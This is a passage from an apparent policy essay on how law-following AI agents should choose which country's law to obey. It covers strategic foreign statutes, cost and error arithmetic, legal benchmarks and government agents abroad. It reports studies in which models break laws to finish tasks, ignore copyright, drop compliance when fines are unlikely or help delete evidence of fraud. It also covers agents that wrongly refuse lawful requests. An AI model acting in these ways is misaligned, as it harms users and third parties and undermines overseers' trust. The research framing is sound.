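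A baseline with exceptions would encourage legislatures to declare ordinary rules essential to public order, as Belgium did with its worker-protection laws. Uniform rules are harder to exploit, but fixing them takes longer.

### Passing laws for other people's agents

Governments have written laws for the whole world, but limited enforcement has usually kept them from having much effect. An agent committed to the law would change this by complying even without sanctions, which *Superintelligence and Law* counts as an advantage. Such compliance is mostly good within one country, but it might also let a government control agents abroad just by passing a statute.

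A simple model shows why a government could be tempted to pass a law it doesn't enforce abroad. Let b be the value the government puts on stopping everyone abroad from doing something, such as criticizing its ruler. Passing a law costs c. Enforcing it abroad costs another e and stops only a fraction q of the acts, so the government gains by passing and enforcing the law only if qb is greater than c + e. Now suppose a fraction s of the acts would be carried out by AI agents that always obey the law. The law stops those acts without enforcement, so the government gains by passing it whenever sb is greater than c.

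Say b is 100, c is 1, e is 30 and q is 5%, and agents carry out 20% of the acts. The government's net gain is then:

| Government's choice | No law-following agents | Agents carry out 20% of the acts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass no law | 0 | 0 |
| Pass a law but don't enforce it abroad | −1 | 19 |
| Pass a law and enforce it abroad | −26 | −7 |

The government does best to pass a law and leave it unenforced abroad as long as agents perform more than 1% of the acts. Without agents, it does best to pass no law. In neither case does it count the harm to people abroad. Passing laws may also take less work in future. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally.

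The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out retaliation. If other countries responded with trade measures that cost the government 25, it would lose 6 by passing the law. Other countries could also create a true conflict for the agent by forbidding companies to let their agents obey the law, much as the EU forbids its companies to comply with the American embargo on Cuba.

If agents kept refusing ordinary requests because of distant governments' laws, many users would switch to agents that obeyed fewer laws, and s would fall. Each government that abused the rule would make it less useful to the others, as in an overused fishery. Developers might drop the rule before that happened. This may be the strongest practical check on abuse, but it works by making agents less likely to follow laws, including those that deserve obedience.

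### Hong Kong and London

No precedent involves AI agents, but Hong Kong's National Security Law, which Beijing imposed in June 2020, comes close to applying to everyone in the world. Article 38 extends it to people who are not permanent residents of Hong Kong and who commit its offenses against the territory from outside. Article 29 makes it an offense to ask a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. Read literally, the two articles cover someone in Ohio who writes to a senator in favor of such sanctions.

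Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for some activists who live abroad, but can't arrest them there. Britain, Canada and Australia are among the countries that suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong. The letter writer in Ohio can ignore Article 38 unless they plan to visit Hong Kong. An AI agent that obeyed Article 38 would refuse to draft the letter.

Companies generally treat Hong Kong's restrictions as local. In 2024 a Hong Kong court banned certain uses of the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong", and YouTube blocked 32 videos of it for viewers in the territory but left them available elsewhere. An agent could restrict a video by country in the same way, but it can't do this with a letter to a senator that is legal in some countries and illegal in others.

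England's libel law reached people abroad without any such plan. For years, foreign claimants with slight connections to England sued there because its law favored claimants, a practice critics called libel tourism. In the best-known case, the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz sued Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American writer, over a book on the funding of terrorism. Only 23 copies had reached England, through online sales. Ehrenfeld did not defend the case, and in 2005 a judge awarded bin Mahfouz and two of his sons £10,000 each.

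Congress responded with the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stops American courts from enforcing most foreign libel judgments. In 2013 Britain's Parliament stopped English courts from hearing most libel cases against people from outside Europe unless England was clearly the best place to sue.

The SPEECH Act would not help an agent under cumulative compliance, because it only blocks enforcement and doesn't deny that English law applies. Congress would have to specify which foreign laws agents may disregard. The case also suggests that a well-meaning country's ordinary laws could cause as much trouble as a hostile statute, since claimants found they could use English libel law to silence American writers even though it wasn't made for that purpose.

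### One judge and every agent

Courts, like legislatures, could change what agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single American district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law. Judges would come under more pressure as agents did more important work. Even honest judges make mistakes and hold unusual legal views, and agents would spread both much more widely than an ordinary ruling does. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, decide disputes about the law for these agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

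In 2025 the US Supreme Court sharply limited the power of individual federal judges to block government policies nationwide. That limit might not help here, since it restricts what judges can order. An agent trying to work out what a statute means would still treat a new ruling as evidence, even if the judge hadn't ordered it to do anything.

The proposal concerns only American courts, but the problem is worse across borders. Under cumulative compliance, a judge in any connected state could change what agents do abroad, and some of those judges answer to their governments. Choosing a panel of judges at random doesn't help if the same government appointed all of them. The agent could wait for a higher court to confirm a surprising ruling, but a government that controls the judges can usually get that confirmation too.

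### Which laws an agent could disregard

The simplest safeguard against strategic laws is to have the agent obey a state's law only if that state has a connection to the act. This would make most statutes that claim to apply worldwide harmless and reduce the number of vetoes, as the arithmetic for four states shows. But states have some control over what counts as a connection. International law lets a state punish foreigners for certain acts abroad that threaten its security, such as forging its currency, and defenders of Article 38 can appeal to that principle. A designer could accept the principle for forgery and spying but not for political speech, though many governments would reject the distinction.

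A reasonableness test, like the one Justice Scalia proposed in *Hartford Fire*, could exclude laws that passed the first test. Hong Kong's interest in a letter from Ohio to an American senator seems weak compared with America's. The test would protect many users, but it might not stop governments from passing such laws. In the model, a government loses 1 by passing a law and gains 20 if agents obey it, so it still gains on average unless agents reject at least 95% of such laws. Agents would also have to apply the test without favoring their developer's country.

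An agent could also give less weight to laws aimed at agents. If a statute forbids an AI system to criticize the government but lets people do so, the legislature may simply want to use the agent's obedience. But some laws single out AI for good reasons. The AI Act requires AI systems to identify themselves, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that governments will need new laws for agents' behavior. A legislature could also get around this safeguard by passing the same ban for everyone and never enforcing it against people.

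A better test is whether the state applies the law to people within its reach. This discourages strategic laws, because the government has to impose the ban on its own residents and face their anger. The test works best against governments that face elections. It would not exclude the National Security Law, which Hong Kong has enforced against its own residents with long prison sentences.

Developers could publish a list of the laws their agents recognize and add new ones only after a review. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow. If the review took several months, a government would get no immediate reward for passing a strategic law, and other governments would have time to object. The delay would also help people keep up if governments used AI to change their laws very quickly, a risk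 that *Superintelligence and Law* raises. But it would do harm when a country urgently banned a dangerous drug, so the list would need a faster route for emergencies. Governments would then try to use that route for other laws.

Whoever kept the list would also come under pressure. In 2019 Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, a day after Chinese state media attacked the company over it. Apple said the app had endangered officers and residents. A government with a large market could make similar demands about the list, while a small country with a better claim might be ignored. Disclosure would let outsiders see which laws the developer had added and ask why.

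## Whether agents can check their actions against many legal systems

Nearly every candidate rule requires an agent to check the law of at least one foreign country before it acts. A lawyer could research in a few days how four legal systems apply to the report on the German man, but an agent may have only a minute, and its user may be paying only a few cents for the job.

### The steps of a legal check

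The agent has to describe the act in legal terms, find the states connected with it, retrieve their current law, interpret that law, resolve any conflicts and record its reasons. It can't always take these steps in order. The right description depends on the law, since the report is a disclosure of court records in California but data processing under the GDPR. The agent also doesn't learn that the user's motive matters until it reads the UAE statute, so it has to go back and ask about it.

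Finding the connected states takes legal judgment as well as facts. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that an AI system must separate which court can hear a case from whose law governs it. Both can depend on facts such as where someone habitually lives or where the damage occurred, and judges have some freedom in deciding these.

An agent may fail to retrieve a law because it isn't available. Some American regulations require companies to follow technical standards that private bodies sell. Saudi judges have long decided many criminal cases from religious scholarship, without a written criminal code. The UAE's cybercrime law is online, but the official text is in Arabic and an English translation may be wrong.

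Laws also change. An agent working on 2 August 2026 from a week-old copy of the EU's AI Act would have applied high-risk rules that the EU had just postponed. Linna and Linna add that one statute can take effect in stages, with transitional provisions that keep parts of the old law in force.

Even the current text of a statute may be misleading without the case law. An agent that read France's old defamation rules without the rulings that struck them down would wrongly conclude that the user could not use truth as a defence. Earlier decisions bind courts in some countries but are only persuasive in others. Statutes also borrow provisions from each other, sometimes to be applied only "where applicable", which leaves the reader to work out what applies.

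### Tests of legal knowledge

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep the laws of China, California and Germany apart. It used 385 sets of facts that name no country, covering contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law, to make 6,149 questions about the three legal systems. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In California the teenager may be able to cancel the contract, while in China and Germany its validity may depend on a guardian's approval.

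GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered at least 98% of questions that named one country. They did about as well at picking the right combination of answers for three countries. The hardest task was matching each country with its own conclusion from a list. Claude matched all three correctly 87% of the time, GPT 44% and Gemini 41%.

The low scores for GPT and Gemini look more like trouble with the answer format than with the law. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 51%. The scores for each jurisdiction also suggest that when GPT and Gemini failed, they usually got all three jurisdictions wrong, whereas a model that confused China with Germany would still get California right. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but attach them to the wrong jurisdiction, which may be true of some models.

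The high scores should also be discounted somewhat. The researchers kept a question only if three models, including earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, agreed on the answer and the legal sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. This process removed many bad questions, but it probably also removed hard ones on which competent lawyers might disagree.

The models were much worse at citing the law. On a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing citations, the three models scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 on questions about one country and between 19 and 52 on the matching task. Giving them retrieved legal texts helped only a little. An agent could therefore reach the right verdict but record the wrong statute as its reason, which would make its records unreliable for anyone checking its work.

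An agent's instructions may not specify which country's law matters. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. A Chinese speaker in Munich could easily get an answer based on the wrong country's law. Unlike these models, an agent often has an address or other location data. When it has none, Wang and Suresh's advice to ask for the location still applies.

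Once the facts and the rule are clear, models can be very good at choice of law. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who compared models with human judges on a complex choice-of-law case. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner wasn't sure this made the models better judges, because law students also apply rules rigidly. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its decision.

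Models agree less when the law leaves people a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 always advised breaking it, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models are now old. Neither answer is necessarily a legal mistake, but a company that picks a model may unknowingly pick an attitude to legal obligations too.

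These tests cover only a small part of the world's law. MultiLegalPile, a large collection of legal text for training models, covers 17 jurisdictions, according to *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*. Researchers have built separate tests for several other countries. One of these tests, *NitiBench+* (2026), covers 17 fields of Thai law and how that law changes over time.

The American states are an easier test than the world's countries, since they publish their statutes in English and share many legal concepts. An agent that can't reliably survey these 50 similar legal systems is unlikely to manage 195 very different ones. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) assembled a collection of state law with a test on labor law, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined AI surveys of state statutes. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, already sells AI surveys of all 50 states, which it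 promises to deliver within minutes.

### Knowing the law and following it

An agent can answer a legal question correctly and still break the law while doing a task. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 innocent-sounding requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally under EU law. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally 55% of the time, and putting the text of the relevant law in its instructions made almost no difference. Those models are well out of date. The test was also weak in one category, where the models used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials and the researchers had to discard the rest.

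Later tests found similar behavior in newer models. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 240 programming tasks with regulatory requirements that the instructions didn't mention. Larger models wrote programs that worked better, but they often put finishing the task ahead of complying with the requirements.

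*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, T-shirts and investor presentations. Half the available pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and an agent had to open a file's data to tell which kind it was. When copyright wasn't mentioned, models chose a protected picture 38–50% of the time. Picking at random would give 50%, so many of them were hardly checking. The researchers reviewed 100 violations. In about 45, the agent had never opened the copyright information. In about 25 others, it had read the notice but chosen the picture anyway, for instance because it assumed the user had already paid.

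People did no better at first, choosing protected pictures 36% of the time. But when the instructions mentioned copyright, their rate fell to between 0 and 7%, while the models' fell only to between 10 and 25%. A reminder to check the law helps, although a designer would have to include one for every field of law.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents act when obeying a rule costs money. The agent bought printer toner for a company, and its instructions included a state rule that suppliers must have an environmental certificate. Certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much. When the rule was a plain command, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while several other models' compliance didn't change.

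This is how O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman would behave. It also matters for designing legal databases, since listing the penalty beside a rule might make some agents less likely to obey it. Okamoto and colleagues found overall compliance rates from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models, but some of their wordings made the certificate optional, so not every failure they counted would have been illegal.

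Some models will even help with serious crimes. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive told agents to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Most of the tested models usually obeyed, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. No choice-of-law rule would have made the other models refuse, because deleting such evidence is illegal almost everywhere.

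### Databases, prompts and a legal context clause

Kolt and colleagues suggest both databases and system-prompt rules. A system prompt can include an instruction to follow German privacy law for people living in Germany, but it does not have room for all of that law, so the agent would have to look up the details in the database. Kolt and colleagues also want tests of whether systems identify the right jurisdiction in practice.

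Even one place can have many sources of law. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that checks texts against 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international instruments. The agent scores and corrects the texts, explains its findings and passes some cases to a human.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a company would tie its registered agent to contracts that software can read. A separate component, the legal interlock, would check each act against those contracts before the agent could carry it out. It could allow the act, deny it, send it to a responsible person, or forward it to another part of the system for a decision.

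These contracts can include a "legal context clause", which lists the agent's jurisdictions and activities and refers to the relevant statutes and court decisions. For each act, details such as the other party's jurisdiction and the type of data determine which provisions apply. If somebody has turned a provision into code, software applies it automatically. Otherwise, an evaluator reads the text or a person decides. The system records which version of each provision it used, which is a better safeguard than relying on a model's own explanation of its reasons.

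The clause depends on governments publishing their laws in a form that software can retrieve. Australia's federal register can supply a statute as it stood on a given date. Singapore's website shows past versions but has no published interface for software, and the authoritative text is in the Government Gazette. Registers may also publish an amendment after it takes effect. Governments have turned few laws into code, mostly simple rules on matters such as benefits and taxes.

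In a cross-border sale, the clause could bring in the law of the buyer's country. The man in Germany has no dealings with the agent, so someone would have to make sure that German law counted too. Blycha and colleagues describe the clause without explaining which provision prevails when two countries' laws conflict. The interlock escalates acts that its contracts can't resolve, so a true conflict would presumably go to a person, who would still need a rule for choosing between the laws.

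Some evidence suggests that software around a model can help. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, who built a system for public-sector advice that required citations and passed risky questions to a human. The system improved all four models they tested, across about 12,600 responses in South Australia and Victoria. Moving it from one state to the other required changing only a configuration file. But those states share a language and much of their law, so moving the system to Dubai would be far harder.

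### Errors and costs across 195 countries

Suppose an agent checks a lawful act against the laws of 195 countries, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly finding a violation in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the act passes every check is 0.999^195, or about 82%, so the agent wrongly refuses about 18% of lawful acts. These refusals are in addition to any that real bans cause.

Suppose the agent reads 20,000 tokens (word fragments, about 15,000 words in total) of law for each country and writes 1,000 tokens of analysis. At Anthropic's 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, checking each country's law would cost 7.5 cents. Prices vary a lot between models and change often, so this is only a rough estimate.

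| Countries checked | Lawful acts wrongly refused | 20-act jobs with at least one wrong refusal | Cost per act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | $0.30 |
| 40 | 4% | 55% | $3.00 |
| 195 | 18% | 98% | $14.63 |

$14.63 is too much to pay for checking whether an agent may book a dentist's appointment. The agent could first identify the connected countries, which might take another 2,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing and add about a cent. If this leaves four countries, the check costs about 31 cents in total. A deployer could save more by storing results. An online shop that has checked whether Britain allows advertisements for melatonin needs to check again only when the law changes.

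Narrowing the list creates a different risk, because the agent may leave out a country whose law forbids the act and then break that law without having checked it. A designer could have the agent use a longer list for acts that are expensive or hard to reverse.

The errors would not be independent, since the same model would do all the checks. If it misread the facts, it might make the same mistake for 50 countries. Errors that occur together lower the share of lawful acts that trigger at least one false alarm. If all 195 checks always failed together, the agent would wrongly refuse only 0.1% of lawful acts. But a second check by the same model would also be less likely to catch a mistake in the first.

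The assumed error rate of 0.1% is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate for one country is no higher than that, a tester would have to test about 3,000 lawful acts and get no false alarms. For 195 countries, that comes to nearly 600,000 test cases, and lawyers would have to confirm that every act was lawful. CrossLex, by comparison, has about 6,000 questions on three legal systems.

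### Doubts that better models can't remove

Better models should make most of this work much easier. Current models can already read foreign statutes quickly, and cheaper ones would make it practical to check the laws of more countries. Developers can probably also train agents to look up the law without a reminder and to obey it even when the fine is small, since some models already obey in that situation.

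Other difficulties depend on people outside the AI company. An agent can't read a government's laws unless the government publishes them. The user in Dubai may lie about the reason for the report, and knowing the law won't help the agent discover the real one.

Some legal questions have no settled answer yet. German law sets no fixed cutoff for reporting old convictions, so even the best possible agent might estimate an 80% chance that a court would forbid the report. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and Kolt and colleagues list this required level of assurance as a separate design decision. An agent that refuses whenever the risk of illegality exceeds 5% will block a lot of lawful reporting, while one that refuses only above 50% will publish some reports that courts later find unlawful.

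More legal research also wouldn't help the agent decide which country's law should prevail. The models Posner tested made no mistakes in applying a choice-of-law rule, but American law had already supplied that rule.

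## Government-operated AI agents acting abroad

Governments regularly order their officers to break other countries' laws. An officer who bribes a clerk in a foreign ministry commits a crime there, even if a minister at home approved the bribe in writing. As governments give more of this work to AI agents, designers will have to decide whether a law-following agent may do it.

Yet the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. According to the Institute for Law & AI's workshop report, lawsuits and prosecutions are weak checks on officials, who often have legal immunity, whose employers often pay the damages, and who may hope for a pardon. Conscience and fear of prison or scandal still restrain many officials, but an AI agent that merely carries out its principal's wishes has neither by default.

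Suppose GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, tells an AI agent in Cheltenham to copy a missile engineer's emails from a server in Tehran. GCHQ is both deployer and user, so under either one's law the agent follows British law and may proceed with the right warrant. Under the affected party's law, it follows Iranian law and refuses. It also refuses under cumulative compliance, and almost certainly under a baseline with exceptions, since few rules matter more to a state than its ban on foreign spying. Uniform rules don't settle the question, because no treaty generally bans or permits spying in peacetime.

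### What the home state authorizes

Section 7 of Britain's *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets a minister authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be illegal under British law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the work of GCHQ or the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), and that arrangements exist to keep the acts' likely consequences reasonable. An authorization normally lasts six months, and the minister can renew it or attach conditions.

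In 2001 Parliament extended the section to acts done in Britain on equipment believed to be abroad. The extension covers hacking from Cheltenham, although a 2016 law now generally requires a separate warrant for such hacking, approved by a judicial commissioner.

Section 7 removes liability only "in the United Kingdom". IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance powers, made the same point in its annual report for 2017. Nothing in the act is meant to change Iranian law, and Parliament had no power to change it.

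American law likewise gives foreign law little weight in intelligence work. Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence since 1981, does not authorize violations of the US Constitution or federal statutes, but it sets no such limit for foreign law. The main federal anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorized intelligence and police work. In 1996, a staff study for the House intelligence committee estimated that the CIA's clandestine officers broke foreign laws several hundred times a day.

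The American position on police work is similar. In 1989 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the FBI could arrest people abroad even when doing so violated customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The next year, Mexicans working for American drug investigators seized Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a doctor in Guadalajara, and flew him to Texas. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that he could still stand trial, because the extradition treaty with Mexico did not forbid abductions. The trial judge later acquitted him for lack of evidence.

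### Acting on another state's territory

The leading case on how far a state may act outside its borders is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The year before, the French steamer *Lotus* hit and sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only France, as the flag state of the *Lotus*, could try him. The judges split six to six, and the court's president decided the case for Turkey with his casting vote.

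The judgment lets states apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it, which is the part lawyers mostly remember. The court was much stricter about states acting abroad. Without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try the officer in Constantinople but could not have sent police to Marseille to fetch him.

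Computers make this limit hard to apply. A British police officer who searches a house in Tehran is plainly exercising power there, but it is less clear whether an officer who copies a file from Tehran without leaving Britain is doing so. France's government says that another state's intrusion into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule against such intrusions, although other rules of international law may still forbid some of them.

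Many lawyers also treat spying differently from policing. They think espionage doesn't in itself violate international law, though the methods may. They regard gathering evidence for a prosecution, however, as an exercise of state power. If they are right, an agent that could lawfully copy a file from a foreign server for GCHQ could violate international law by copying the same file for the police.

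Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, the 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets investigators access data in another country without that country's approval in two cases. They may read publicly available data wherever it is stored, and they may obtain private data stored in another member state if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. The drafters couldn't agree on other situations, so they neither authorized nor ruled out access in them. Russia has refused to join, largely because of this article.

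### Two Russians in Seattle

In 2000 the FBI was investigating a group in Chelyabinsk, Russia, that broke into American companies' computers, stole credit card numbers and demanded money. The bureau set up a fake security company in Seattle called Invita and invited one of the suspects, Alexey Ivanov, to a job interview. He came in November with Vasiliy Gorshkov. During the meeting, Gorshkov used one of Invita's computers to log in to servers in Russia, and a hidden program recorded his keystrokes.

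The FBI arrested both men. Investigators then used Gorshkov's password to enter the Russian servers and copy their contents, because they feared that someone in Chelyabinsk would delete the evidence. They copied the files without a warrant but obtained one before reading them. The files included details of more than 56,000 credit cards.

Gorshkov asked a federal court in Seattle to exclude the evidence, but the judge refused in May 2001. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, did not protect a foreigner's property in Russia, and that copying the data was not a seizure because its owners could still use it. He thought the risk of deletion would have made the copying reasonable even if the amendment had applied. He also held that Russian law did not apply to the investigators' actions. A jury convicted Gorshkov, who received three years in prison.

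Ivanov was charged in Connecticut and argued that American law could not cover what he had typed in Russia. The judge rejected that argument in December 2001 because Ivanov had broken into a company's computers in Connecticut and the harm occurred there. Ivanov later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison.

These two rulings are hard to reconcile. Ivanov was subject to American law when he broke into a Connecticut computer from Chelyabinsk, but American investigators were not subject to Russian law when they entered a Chelyabinsk computer from Seattle. The investigators had a much better reason than Ivanov did, but that doesn't determine which country's law applies. The mirror-image test that British courts use in extradition would have treated both acts alike.

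In August 2002 Russia's security service, the FSB, opened a criminal case against Michael Schuler, one of the FBI investigators, for unauthorized access to computer information. It sent the papers to the US Justice Department and asked it to act. Schuler never stood trial in Russia, and the FBI had already given him an award for his work on the investigation.

### A kidnapping in Milan

Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, had refugee status in Italy. On February 17, 2003, men working for the CIA seized him on a street in Milan and drove him in a van to Aviano, an air base used by the US Air Force. They flew him to Germany and then to Cairo, where he said Egyptian officials tortured him. Italian police had been investigating him for terrorism, and the abduction ruined their case.

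Milan prosecutors found the kidnappers mainly through mobile phone records. They matched phones used near the scene with calls, hotel bookings and rental cars, and identified more than 20 Americans. In 2009 a court convicted 23 of them in their absence, all but one from the CIA. Robert Seldon Lady, the CIA's chief in Milan, got eight years and the others five. An appeals court lengthened the sentences, and Italy's highest criminal court upheld the convictions in 2012.

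The trial court had not convicted three other Americans because they had been diplomats. An appeals court convicted them in 2013 because kidnapping was not part of a diplomat's job. None of the 26 served a sentence in an Italian prison. Panama detained Lady in 2013 but soon let him fly to the United States, and Italian presidents pardoned several of the group or shortened their sentences.

The European Court of Human Rights held in 2016 that Italian authorities knew, or should have known, that the kidnapping in Milan exposed Nasr to torture. It also criticized Italy for using state secrecy to protect its own intelligence officers. Even if someone in Italian intelligence approved the plan, the kidnapping was still illegal in Milan, so an AI agent should be wary of informal consent from a foreign spy service.

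An AI agent could have tracked Nasr's phone, booked the hotels and chartered the plane, though it could not have pulled him into the van. A human travel clerk might have done this work without knowing its purpose, but an agent running the whole operation would know the purpose and could refuse to help.

### Whether immunity makes the act lawful

Foreign officials can often avoid trial through immunity. Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have personal immunity, which covers everything they do while in office. According to a United Nations memorandum, the International Court of Justice recognized no exception to a serving foreign minister's immunity, even for international crimes. Other officials have functional immunity, which covers only their official acts and continues after they leave office.

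The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has worked since 2007 on rules for state officials' immunity from foreign criminal jurisdiction. ICLRC's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction (ILC)* (2025) quotes the basic rule of functional immunity and reviews the dispute over its exceptions. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), Hua Deng explains that the exceptions now cover nine crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. Deng argues that too few states have recognized such exceptions in practice for them to count as existing law.

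The commission adopted this article by a recorded vote in April 2026, completed the 17 draft articles in May and finished its report in July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The articles bind states only if governments turn them into a treaty or where they restate existing law. In October, Russia told a UN committee that the articles were not a suitable basis for a treaty and asked for several years to study them, according to РАПСИ's *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026). Russia insists on immunity for officials without exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the case its security service opened against Schuler.

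Officials can lack immunity for espionage and ordinary kidnapping even though neither is among the nine crimes. The commission's 2017 commentary said that espionage, sabotage, murder and kidnapping on another state's territory without its consent give rise to no functional immunity, so the list didn't need to include them. An English court took a similar view in 2011 in the case of Khurts Bat, a Mongolian official whom Germany wanted to try for helping abduct a Mongolian in Europe. Bernabei's thesis on officials' immunity treats this as the landmark case. It is unclear whether the ruling also applies to someone who hacks a server from another country.

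Even when immunity applies, it normally prevents a trial but does not make the act lawful. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives diplomats immunity from prosecution, but Article 41 still requires them to respect the host country's laws. In 2002 the International Court of Justice described immunity from jurisdiction as procedural and separate from criminal responsibility. Some lawyers argue instead that an official act counts as the state's act alone, so the official has committed no crime. Even on that view, the state can still be responsible for breaking international law.

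Parking in New York illustrates the difference. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that United Nations diplomats and their families ran up more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets in the city from late 1997 to the end of 2002. Immunity protected them from having to pay, but the parking was still illegal. Diplomats from some countries, including Sweden and Norway, had no unpaid tickets.

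So a law-following agent should not treat immunity as permission to act. GCHQ's officers might escape trial in Tehran, but the copying would still be a crime under Iranian law. The host state's consent, by contrast, can make an act lawful if the official who gives it has the power to do so. Immunity also belongs to the officers' own state, which can waive it and leave them open to trial.

### Three possible designs

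A government could have its agents follow home law only, add the host country's criminal law, or add international law. The three designs treat the following tasks differently:

| Task | Home law only | Home law plus host criminal law | Home law plus international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a foreign ministry's public website | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Copy the engineer's emails from Tehran with a valid British warrant | Allowed | Refused | Disputed |
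| Copy Gorshkov's files from Chelyabinsk as evidence | Allowed | Refused | Probably refused under *Lotus* |
| Arrange the flights that took Nasr to Cairo | Unclear | Refused | Refused |

Home law alone still provides useful protection, especially for people at home. An agent could check that an authorization has the right signature, covers the task and hasn't expired. The *Intelligence Services Act* also requires the head of MI6 to ensure that the service does nothing to further a British political party's interests, so an agent could refuse to gather damaging information abroad about the prime minister's political rivals.

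Home law protects foreigners much less. A US federal statute makes torture abroad, and conspiracy to commit it, a crime, so home law might have stopped the flights to Cairo, but only if the agent had foreseen the torture. Other countries' laws may permit worse. In 2006 Russia's parliament let the president send security forces against terrorists abroad. Later that year, Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer, died of polonium poisoning in London. Russia denied involvement, but in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible. If British agents may follow only their home law abroad, it is hard to explain why Russian agents may not do the same in Britain.

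Also requiring agents to obey the host country's criminal law would protect people like Nasr, but it would end most spying by AI agents. Governments that wanted to spy would use other software, perhaps with no legal limits. The requirement would also give repressive hosts too much power. An embassy's agent might have to refuse to contact dissidents because local law forbids dissidents to talk to foreigners.

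Most AI agents working for an embassy will be renewing passports, paying suppliers or arranging visits, and they have no reason to break local law. A government could make the host country's law the default and allow departures only under a specific written authorization. It could also rule out killing, kidnapping and torture even with an authorization. These rules would leave espionage possible without letting every official use an exemption meant for spies.

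International law offers a standard that the home state has at least partly accepted. The fullest proposal is *Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, in which states would deploy agents that generally follow orders but refuse any act that would breach a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on new treaties about advanced AI, which might, for example, ban agents from attacking critical infrastructure. They think the approach could later extend to trade, arms control and human rights.

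Their main argument is about trust between governments. An AI henchman may break a treaty to help its government, even if nobody ordered it to. Other states can't easily tell whether the breach was ordered, so they may assume it was. Human officials sometimes refuse orders to break a treaty, leak them to the press or fear foreign sanctions, while AI agents may do none of these. If governments could show each other that their agents would refuse to break treaties, they might need fewer intrusive inspections, which can reveal military secrets.

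Maas and Olasunkanmi also want the deploying state to answer for what its agents do. They would update how lawyers interpret the existing rules on state responsibility so that the agents' acts count as the state's own, without making the agents legal persons. A government then couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. International law is less clear when officials claim immunity. Fife (2026) reports in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* that the commission's drafters considered saying that a state that claims immunity for an official may thereby accept responsibility for the official's act. They left this out because it raised questions they had not studied enough.

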